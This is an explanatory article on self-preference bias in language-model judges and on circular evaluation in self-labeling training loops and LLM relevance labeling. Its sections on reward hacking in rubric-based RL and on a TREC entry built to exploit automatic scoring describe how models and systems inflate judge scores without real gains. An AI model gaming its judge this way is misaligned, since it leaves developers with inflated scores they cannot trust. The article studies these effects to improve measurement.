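# Self-preference bias and circular evaluation in measuring the gains of self-labeling language models

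## How a self-labeling loop is scored, and how the scoring becomes circular

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to favor its own output more than its quality warrants when acting as a judge, which means scoring an output or picking the better of two. The bias matters most in a self-labeling loop, where models are trained in rounds and each model's own labels, grades or preferences are used to train the next. Developers run these loops because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and for the same reason they often use a judge to score the finished model. If that judge is the model that produced the labels, or a close relative of it, the score can rise from round to round without the model getting any better. Researchers use the term circular evaluation for scoring a system with a model that helped build it or runs inside it, or with a relative of that model.

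### One round of the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early and unusually complete account of a self-labeling loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which produced their first model, M1.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human examples.
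2. M1 wrote four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. M1 graded each of its own answers from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The grades varied from one try to the next, so the researchers took three and averaged them.
4. The researchers paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one and threw out pairs with equal grades.
5. They trained M1 on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The result was M2.

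M2 then generated and graded the next set of answers, and its labels were used to train M3. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. No new human labels were added after the start, so any answer M1 wrongly graded as good was labeled good in M2's training data.

To test whether the rounds had helped, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 256 test prompts. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%. The researchers also reported each model's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent, on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. With GPT-4 as judge and GPT-4 Turbo as opponent, the win rate was 9.94% for M1, 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3.

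This loop used both common formats of judging. Its labels came from *single-output judging*, in which the judge grades one answer, and its evaluation came from *pairwise judging*, in which the judge picks one of two answers. Pairwise verdicts can also serve as labels. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a loop for models that reason about sound, the model samples a group of K candidates and a copy of the same weights compares them two at a time. Each candidate's reward is its average result against the other K − 1. Training adds this to a separate reward for a verified outcome. When every comparison has one winner, the pairwise rewards in a group always average one half, however good the answers are. They can therefore rank candidates within a group but cannot show progress between rounds, which a pairwise judge can measure only against a fixed opponent.

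The *training judge* is the judge whose verdicts become labels or rewards. In the Llama loop, the model was its own training judge. An evaluating judge is a *related judge* if it is the same model as the labeler, descends from it, or belongs to its model family. It is an *independent judge* if it comes from another family and took no part in training. GPT-4 is an independent judge for a Llama model. Claude 2 also comes from another family, but it is not independent because Yuan and colleagues used its verdicts to decide when to stop training.

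In practice, it can be hard to keep the evaluation judges independent of the training judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one judge and then scored the same answers, by the same written criteria, with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Any gap between the two scores must therefore come from the judges. But both of their training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, were OpenAI models, as is GPT-5.4. The panel had to be unanimous on each criterion, which limits the effect of any leniency GPT-5.4 shares with the training judges. The team treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

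A judge's scores can favor models from its own family. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results by predicted relevance, into judges and had each one score search systems built on all eight. Each judge tended to rate its own re-ranker highest and others from the same family next. The judge made from RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and the larger RankLLaMA-13B second, while the judge made from RankLLaMA-13B ranked them in the opposite order.

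To check any of these judges, an evaluator needs a *gold set* of items with trusted labels that are kept out of training and model selection. The labels come from humans, an answer key or executed tests.

### What the measured gain contains

Take the judge's mean score over a model's outputs and call it J. Call the gold score on the same outputs, expressed on the same scale, Q. The difference b = J − Q is the judge–gold gap, or the judge's bias for short, and so J = Q + b. Write that down for the first round and for a later round t, and subtract:

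J<sub>t</sub> − J<sub>1</sub> = (Q<sub>t</sub> − Q<sub>1</sub>) + (b<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>)

The left side is the *measured gain*, the first bracket is the *true gain*, and the second bracket is the change in the bias b. The equation is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any judge and any loop, whatever causes the judge's errors. Self-preference is one part of b, and a preference for long answers or general leniency could also contribute.

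*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's score for a single answer in nearly the same way, into the true reward, a bias term and random noise. It defines reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward during training, as a rise in expected bias while the expected true reward stays flat or falls. J and Q are means because averaging over many answers shrinks the noise, though on a small test set some of it will remain in b.

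Suppose a loop produces these figures:

| | First round | Later round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score (J) | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Gold score (Q) | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| Judge–gold gap (b) | 5 | 17 | +12 |

A developer who has only the top row will report a gain of 15 points, and 12 of them are bias.

If the gap is instead 5 in both rounds, the same true gain takes J from 60 to 63. The developer correctly reports a gain of 3 points, even though both scores are 5 points too high. A constant bias cancels when a developer compares a model with its own earlier version. The measured gain is too large only if the bias grows between rounds, and too small if it shrinks.

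To prove that a gain is inflated, a critic therefore has to show that self-preference grew, not just that it exists. It did grow in a run that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout*, where the gap between the training judge and a reference judge widened from 29 to 44 points. Their reference was a stronger model from another family and was not backed by human labels, so they interpret only the change in the gap, not its size. The identity supports this choice. If the reference score is Q + c, where c is the reference's own fixed error, then c cancels out of any change over time, and the widening equals the growth in b. This calculation fails if the reference's error shifts as the model changes, which Yang and colleagues concede their test cannot rule out by itself.

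Between two different models the cancellation fails. For models A and B,

J<sub>A</sub> − J<sub>B</sub> = (Q<sub>A</sub> − Q<sub>B</sub>) + (b<sub>A</sub> − b<sub>B</sub>)

Let A be the loop's later model with the constant gap of 5, so that Q is 58 and J is 63. Let B be an unrelated model with a gold score of 60, which the judge also scores at 60. The judge puts A three points ahead, while the gold set puts it two points behind, so a bias can reverse a ranking without growing. A judge that added 5 points to every model's score would not change the order. Such general leniency seems to be common, at least in document search, where *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that model judges tend to give higher relevance labels than human assessors do. Only the part of b that differs between competitors distorts a leaderboard, and self-preference differs between them by definition.

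The identity needs care in two places, one of which is the top of the scale. Suppose the gold score is 60 and the judge's score, J, is 95 out of 100, a gap of 35. If the next model's gold score is 15 points higher, J can rise by at most 5, so the gap must fall to 25 or less. The identity still holds (5 = 15 − 10 if J reaches 100), but the bias cannot stay constant, and the lenient judge understates the progress.

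The other is the win rate, which does not rise in proportion to quality. If the chance of winning follows the logistic curve often used for paired comparisons, with 50% for equal answers, a model that improves from one unit below its opponent to level with it should raise its win rate from 27% to 50%, a gain of 23 points. If the judge favors the opponent by a constant one unit, the same improvement raises the win rate from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. The constant bias therefore hides about a third of the gain. The AlpacaEval figures above come from a similar setup, in which GPT-4 judged answers against those of a related model, GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 steadily favored GPT-4 Turbo, all three win rates are too low, and the differences between them probably are too.

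A different problem arises when the judge is related to both models, as when it compares M2 with M1. If the judge favors both equally, the two advantages cancel and the verdict is fair. But that verdict doesn't show how large the bias is, so it doesn't justify trusting the same judge to evaluate an unrelated model. If M2 has moved closer to the judge's preferences than M1, the extra favor raises M2's win rate. There is also no initial bias to subtract, because a model compared with its own copy gets a 50% win rate from any judge that treats the two positions alike. Any bias that appears later therefore inflates the measured gain by its full amount.

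### Re-ranking with the judge: the UMBRELA demonstration

Circular evaluation does not depend on training. The clearest example comes from document search, where researchers changed nothing except the order of some lists.

Evaluators score search systems against relevance labels, which record how well each passage answers each query. A common scale, set out in *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025), runs from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one that is devoted to it and contains the exact answer. Human assessors traditionally assign these labels, but the open-source tool UMBRELA prompts a language model, GPT-4o, to assign them instead. Its developers tested it on the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, the evaluation campaign that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. UMBRELA's labels put the competing systems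 in nearly the same order as human labels did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal.) The developers concluded that such labels could replace fully manual ones.

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had already objected, in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, that a model good enough to label documents is also good enough to rank them, and that using it for both would inflate the score, "possibly with perfect performance". Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated that case on the TREC data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They reordered every submitted system's ranked list by UMBRELA's labels, keeping the original order among passages with equal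 labels, then scored the new lists once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human ones. Their measure was normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds up the relevance grades in a list, gives more weight to the top positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order, so that a perfect ranking gets 1.

Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. In the identity, b was therefore at least 0.23 for each of them.

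Part of the rise was a real gain, since the re-ranked lists were also consistently better than the originals by human labels. Clarke and Dietz accept that UMBRELA is a strong ranking method, but argue that it no longer works as a measure once the systems under test contain it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. If an evaluator declared BM25's own top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten, and nobody would accept the test.

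The order of the systems suffered as well. Kendall's tau between the UMBRELA ranking and the human ranking came out as follows:

| Systems compared | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

For the top 60, the share of pairs on which the two rankings disagreed rose from 8% to 18%. The negative figure for the top five is weaker evidence than the inflated scores, because five systems make only ten pairs and human assessors had judged just 27 queries. A value of −0.40 means that seven of the ten pairs were reversed. Agreement among the top systems was also poor before any re-ranking, so circularity cannot account for all of the disagreement.

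A system can gain an advantage under an automatic judge without containing that judge. The WaterlooClarke team tried to exploit the automatic scoring with an entry to the track. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade and compare them with prompts from earlier work, and submitted the resulting order. The entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment. Its labels came from the same underlying model as UMBRELA's. A self-labeling loop can gain the same advantage through training, because each round makes the model more likely to produce outputs that the training judge grades highly.

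### The ceiling on what model-made labels can measure

In the cases so far, a related judge made systems look too good, but Ian Soboroff of NIST argues that model-made labels also make some systems look too bad. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) starts from the same observation as the other papers, that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task whether the decision is used to rank the document or to score a ranking. Whoever writes the answer key has in effect entered the competition and set the maximum score. A system that matches the key exactly gets full marks, and any system that departs from it loses points, even where the system is right and the key is wrong.

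Suppose a model labels 100 items, gets 80 right, and its labels are used as the answer key. A second model that copies every label, errors included, scores 100. A third model that answers every item correctly scores 80, because it disagrees with the key on the 20 mislabeled items. The third model is 20 points more accurate than the second but scores 20 points lower. Soboroff concludes that a new and better model will measure as worse than the old model that wrote the labels.

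Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also impose a ceiling on measured performance. A second assessor scored against the first one's labels would fall short of perfect because people disagree about relevance. Faggioli and colleagues had likewise noted that a human gold standard cannot be used to detect when machines surpass human judges. Soboroff argues that a ceiling at the level of human performance is tolerable because that is the ideal search systems aim for, whereas a ceiling at the level of last year's model defeats the purpose of the test.

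He allows that a judge can still measure the tested systems usefully if it has information they lack, for instance because its makers tuned it on human labels for the test queries. Faggioli and colleagues considered the same possibility and were less hopeful. If people have to supply the extra information, human labeling remains essential, and if a program can collect it, the system under test could presumably collect it too.

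The strict form of the argument assumes a fixed answer key. Many self-labeling loops have none: the judge reads each answer afresh, and it may recognize a better answer than it could have written. Yuan and colleagues relied on something like this when they trained the judge along with the model, hoping its grading would improve too. A judge that reads each answer is still limited by the differences it can detect. When the later model is right and the judge is mistaken, the judge will still mark the correct answer down, and further rounds with the same judge will push the model away from that answer.

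## Measuring how far a judge favors its own outputs

Self-preference is only one part of the judge–gold gap. To isolate it, researchers have to separate a judge's favor for its own answers from the quality of those answers and from the judge's ordinary mistakes. They also define "own" differently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts favor toward any model in the judge's family, while most of the measures below count favor only toward the judge's own text.

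### Self-selection and the answer key

The simplest measure is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this share for 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges saw every pair in both orders, without the names of the models that wrote the answers, and could declare a tie.

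On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B but in only 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o. The judge was the same, so most of the difference must come from the opponents. Qwen2.5-72B solves far more of these problems than Mistral-7B, so even a fair judge would have picked its answers most of the time. The raw rate therefore doesn't show how much of the preference is due to bias and how much to better answers.

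Because these tasks have answer keys, the researchers could check each choice. They kept the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two figures:

- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of a judge's self-choices in which its own answer was the right one.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* is the share of comparisons lost by the judge's answer, according to the key, in which the judge picked that answer anyway.

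In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, but when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it about 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong judge is rarely wrong, so wrong answers make up a small share of its self-choices even if it nearly always prefers them. Suppose a judge's answer is right in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 88 of its 96 self-choices are correct (92%), but it also picks 8 of its 10 wrong answers (80%).

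### Gold judgments for open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a gold panel gives the same answers. This is the judge–gold gap from the previous section, measured on the judge's own outputs in win-rate points.

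The researchers derive the score from a simple model of choice. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, let s be the extra credit the judge gives its own answer, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. Averaged over all questions,

DBG = E[σ(δ + s) − σ(δ)]

If s is zero, the score is zero however good the judge's answers are.

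Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gold panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would make Qwen look biased toward its own answers, because Llama gave them a win rate of 50.0% on the same pairs.

The "gold" judgments here also come from models. The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of them from the families tested in the main experiments. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, so the panel's overall win rate for the larger model was 66%, close to the human figure of 63%. The panel is therefore more reliable for averages than for single items. The score also misses any preference the panel shares with the tested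 judge, which makes the judge look fairer than it is.

The DBG scores fell steeply as models got larger. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are fairer judges of their own work. Splitting the score into its parts reveals another explanation.

### What a difference from the gold score contains

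Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference between a judge's votes for itself and its true win rate as follows:

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

- **Acc** is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- **LSP**, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
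- **ILSP**, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.

The first product is credit the judge gives itself without having earned it. The second is credit it earned but failed to give itself.

Suppose a judge's answers are better 60% of the time (Acc = 0.6). It votes for its own answer with probability 0.9 when that answer is better and 0.35 when it is worse. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 and the missed credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.14 − 0.06 = +0.08. Adding up the votes gives the same result, since the judge votes for itself 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 68% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than its answers are better.

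A judge that chooses by coin toss has an LSP and ILSP of 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. Its measured bias is +0.40 if its own answers deserve to win 10% of the time and −0.30 if they deserve to win 80% of the time, even though it does not favor itself in either case. A weak model that cannot tell good answers from bad ones will therefore appear to favor its own strongly, because it picks them half the time when they deserve to win far less often. Qwen2.5-0.5B's DBG score of 41.7 is what coin tossing would produce if the model's answers deserved to win 8.3% of the time.

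### Pairs of equal quality

When two answers are equally good, a judge that picks at random will appear neither to favor nor to disfavor its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which were not among the twenty, graded every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average grades differed by at most 0.25.

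Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted a self-choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. A judge easily swayed by position will seldom pick the same answer twice, so they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

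| Judge | Picks its own answer twice | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three did neither. The method could hardly have detected a bias in Llama-3.2-3B, because that judge almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was reversed.

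As the researchers define it, the baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes in style, although they say it does. Every pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer designated once. Whatever the judge's tastes, the baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the order is changed. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will often pick its own without raising its baseline, so the difference includes the effect of any taste that the judge's own writing satisfies.

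The measure also depends on the two graders. In a test on deliberately close cases, they agreed with three human experts 79.8% of the time on whether a pair was equal or unequal. If the graders slightly overrate Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, an accurate judge will vote against those answers in supposedly equal pairs. This error could explain some of Claude's −22.9, and the opposite error could explain some of LongCat's +30.7.

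Pairs of equal quality also exclude the comparisons most harmful to a self-labeling loop, those in which the judge labels its own answer as better when it is worse.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to recognize the right solution, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues added a control:

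1. They took a question that the judge had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly.
2. The judge chose between its own wrong answer and the reference model's right one, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its own.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the right answer in place. The judge chose again.
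4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

A judge that simply doesn't know the right answer should vote for the two wrong answers equally often, for a difference of zero, while a judge that favors its own outputs should vote for its own wrong answer more often. Where several other models had also failed the question, the researchers averaged over all of them. They showed each pair in both orders and used a paired t-test to check whether the difference was above zero. For tasks without an answer key, they counted an answer as "wrong" if a gold judge or panel had rated it below the reference model's answer.

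They reran four earlier studies with this control, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The reruns covered 16 judges and nine datasets: MATH500, MMLU, MBPP+, AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), German–English translation, QuALITY (reading comprehension), and news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In the selected results below, the second column of figures is the first minus the third.

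| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

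Without the control, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-4-Scout look about equally biased on QuALITY. With it, Llama-4-Scout still favors itself, but Qwen2.5-7B is slightly more likely to choose other models' wrong answers than its own. Gemma-2-9B keeps more than half of its apparent bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B votes at almost exactly chance level, regardless of which model wrote the wrong answer.

The GPT-4 result probably reflects the control more than GPT-4 itself. The replacement summaries came from the newer models Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. The gold judge had ranked these summaries below the reference, but they could still have been much better than GPT-4's. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching answers only by whether they lose to the reference allows such differences. Across the datasets, though, the judges' win rates correlated closely (0.85) with those of the models that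 supplied their replacements.

#### What the 89.6% figure measures

The best-known result of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is a figure of 89.6%, but the paper and its lay summary describe this figure in conflicting ways. The abstract mentions it alongside the results that remain significant, as a share of "total self-preference probability mass". The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. The lay summary on the conference page says that 89.6% of reported instances lack the signature of true self-preference.

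The results table supports the introduction. For each judge and dataset, it gives the percentage drop from the judge's votes for its own wrong answer to the excess. In the first row above, the drop from 30.0 to −6.5 is 122%. The unweighted average of these drops is 89.6% over the 50 rows that do not concern news summaries and 93.5% over all 54 rows. In the 50 rows without news summaries, judges voted for their own wrong answers 39% of the time on average, and the average excess was 5 points.

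The figure is an average drop, not a share of cases, so it does not mean that nine in ten judges are unbiased. In 28 of the 54 rows, the excess is still significantly above zero. The average also mixes judges that favor themselves with judges that do the reverse. Rows such as Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where the drop is 167%, offset others where much of the bias remains.

#### What the control changes for a self-labeling loop

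Suppose the judge in the worked example, which votes for its own worse answers with probability 0.35, would also vote for another model's equally bad answers with probability 0.30. Then only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of its 0.14 in unearned credit depends on who wrote the answer, and the other 0.12 comes from errors it would make whoever wrote it.

The poor judging still inflates the score, so a developer measuring how far a score exceeds the gold score needs the whole gap, including the part that Roytburg and colleagues subtract. The excess left after their subtraction helps the developer decide whether to replace the judge. A judge from another family that is equally bad at the task would remove the 0.02 but keep most of the 0.12. Reducing the rest requires a more capable judge or an answer key.

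### Whether stronger judges favor themselves more

Studies seem to disagree about how a model's capability relates to its bias toward its own outputs. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that more accurate models favor their own wrong answers more strongly, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models are less biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between quality and bias.

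The control resolves much of the conflict. Roytburg and colleagues reused the responses that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released, so the two measures can be compared for the same judges on AlpacaEval against the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Judge | DBG score | Excess votes for its own worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | +11.9 |

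The order of the models reverses. The smallest model had a high DBG score because it could not judge, and the larger models had low scores partly because they had fewer bad answers to overrate. When a larger model's answer is the worse one, the model favors it over another model's bad answer by around 10 points.

The pattern is the same on MMLU, where the excess rises from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. In mathematics the trend holds only for Qwen, and only weakly. Qwen2.5-72B has an excess of 20.0 points, but this is based on only 20 examples. Both 70B Llama models are slightly below zero.

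A strong judge might prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats the same faulty reasoning when checking the solution, then votes for the answer that matches its result. A different wrong answer from another model would not get this advantage. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and multiple choice, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B was 11.8 points, against 11.6 with all replacements. For Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Repeated errors may explain part of Qwen2.5-72B's preference, but these judges also respond to something in how the answer is written. The likely causes, discussed in the next section, include familiar wording and recognition of one's own text.

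Bias per mistake and total bias can also move in opposite directions. Self-preference adds roughly (1 − Acc) times the excess to a judge's score. A judge whose answers should lose half their comparisons gains 2 points overall if its excess is 4 points, as does a judge whose answers should lose a tenth of theirs if its excess is 20 points. In a self-labeling loop, the stronger judge would mislabel fewer answers, but its remaining errors would be harder to correct.

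Among more recent models, size is a poor guide to self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested whether each of their 20 models could pick the better of two answers when the graders' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between. A developer who wants a fair judge has to test the exact version, because similar versions can differ widely. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same developer, number of parameters and score on the test, but their biases were 2.4 and 22.6 points, respectively.

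### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. On MATH500, this harmful self-preference fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained for long reasoning usually did even better, with a rate of 34.6% for the version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5-32B. But these models judged their own new answers, so that comparison changes both the judge and the mistakes it has to catch. The reductions were smaller on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 73.4% to 68.5%.

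A judge that reasons may get better at spotting everyone's mistakes, which would lower its votes for its own wrong answers without making it any less partial. Roytburg and colleagues' control can tell the two apart. These are the excess votes, in points, with and without reasoning:

| Judge | MATH500, direct | MATH500, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +18.9 | +10.3 | −4.8 |
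| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | +18.4 | +12.9 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 | +8.3 | +17.1 | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | +0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | +4.4 | +23.3 | +9.7 |

The excess fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on the programming tasks. In mathematics it rose for three judges, with the largest rise, 21 points, for Qwen2.5-14B. This almost reverses the earlier finding that reasoning helped more in mathematics than on MMLU. The individual changes are uncertain because the conditions with and without reasoning used different numbers of examples (148 and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500). Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent, which is fair for mathematics but somewhat harsh for the other two tasks.

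There is little evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference on open-ended tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary instruction-tuned model had a DBG score of 2.6 points, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 4.8, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B had 0.6. QwQ's score is low partly because the gold panel already gave its answers a win rate of 92.4%, and the same bias adds fewer points to a win rate near 100%. Converting the win rates to log-odds, which roughly corrects for this, gives gaps of 0.11, 0.19 and 0.09 in the same order, so QwQ looks about as biased as the ordinary model. With 500 prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

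Yang, Hu and colleagues likewise found that asking four highly biased judges to explain their reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. When they instead had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

They also suggest that stronger reasoning may make models more confident in their own solutions, citing biases of 34 to 54 points for Qwen3-235B-Thinking on three types of task. Those figures are inconsistent with the overall bias of 12.4 points in their main table, because the three types make up 86% of the prompts. By the overall figures, the thinking version is only slightly more biased than the ordinary Qwen3-235B, at 12.4 points against 9.0.

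### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

A laboratory can avoid having to match texts for quality by showing a judge the same text with and without its author's name. Anthropic reported a test of this kind in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's safety evaluations. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, the test measured whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

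*The Quiet Bundling* (2026) similarly reports that two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, did not rate their own company's code more favorably when they reviewed it. Each of its studies used only 25 to 30 tasks, repeated five times, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

The Anthropic test measures the effect of a label naming the author, which judges in a self-labeling loop usually don't see. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Roytburg and colleagues, judges were not told who had written the answers, and many still favored their own. A model could therefore ignore Claude's name on a transcript and still score text higher when it reads like its own.

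## Why judges favor familiar and related outputs

Even without knowing who wrote a text, a judge model may favor its own outputs because it overrates wording it finds predictable or because it recognizes its own writing. These explanations are hard to separate because a model's own text is usually both predictable and recognizable to it.

### Familiar wording

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and picking among the likely ones. The same probabilities show how well the model would have predicted a text by another author. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens, where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gives to token i after reading everything before it,

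perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

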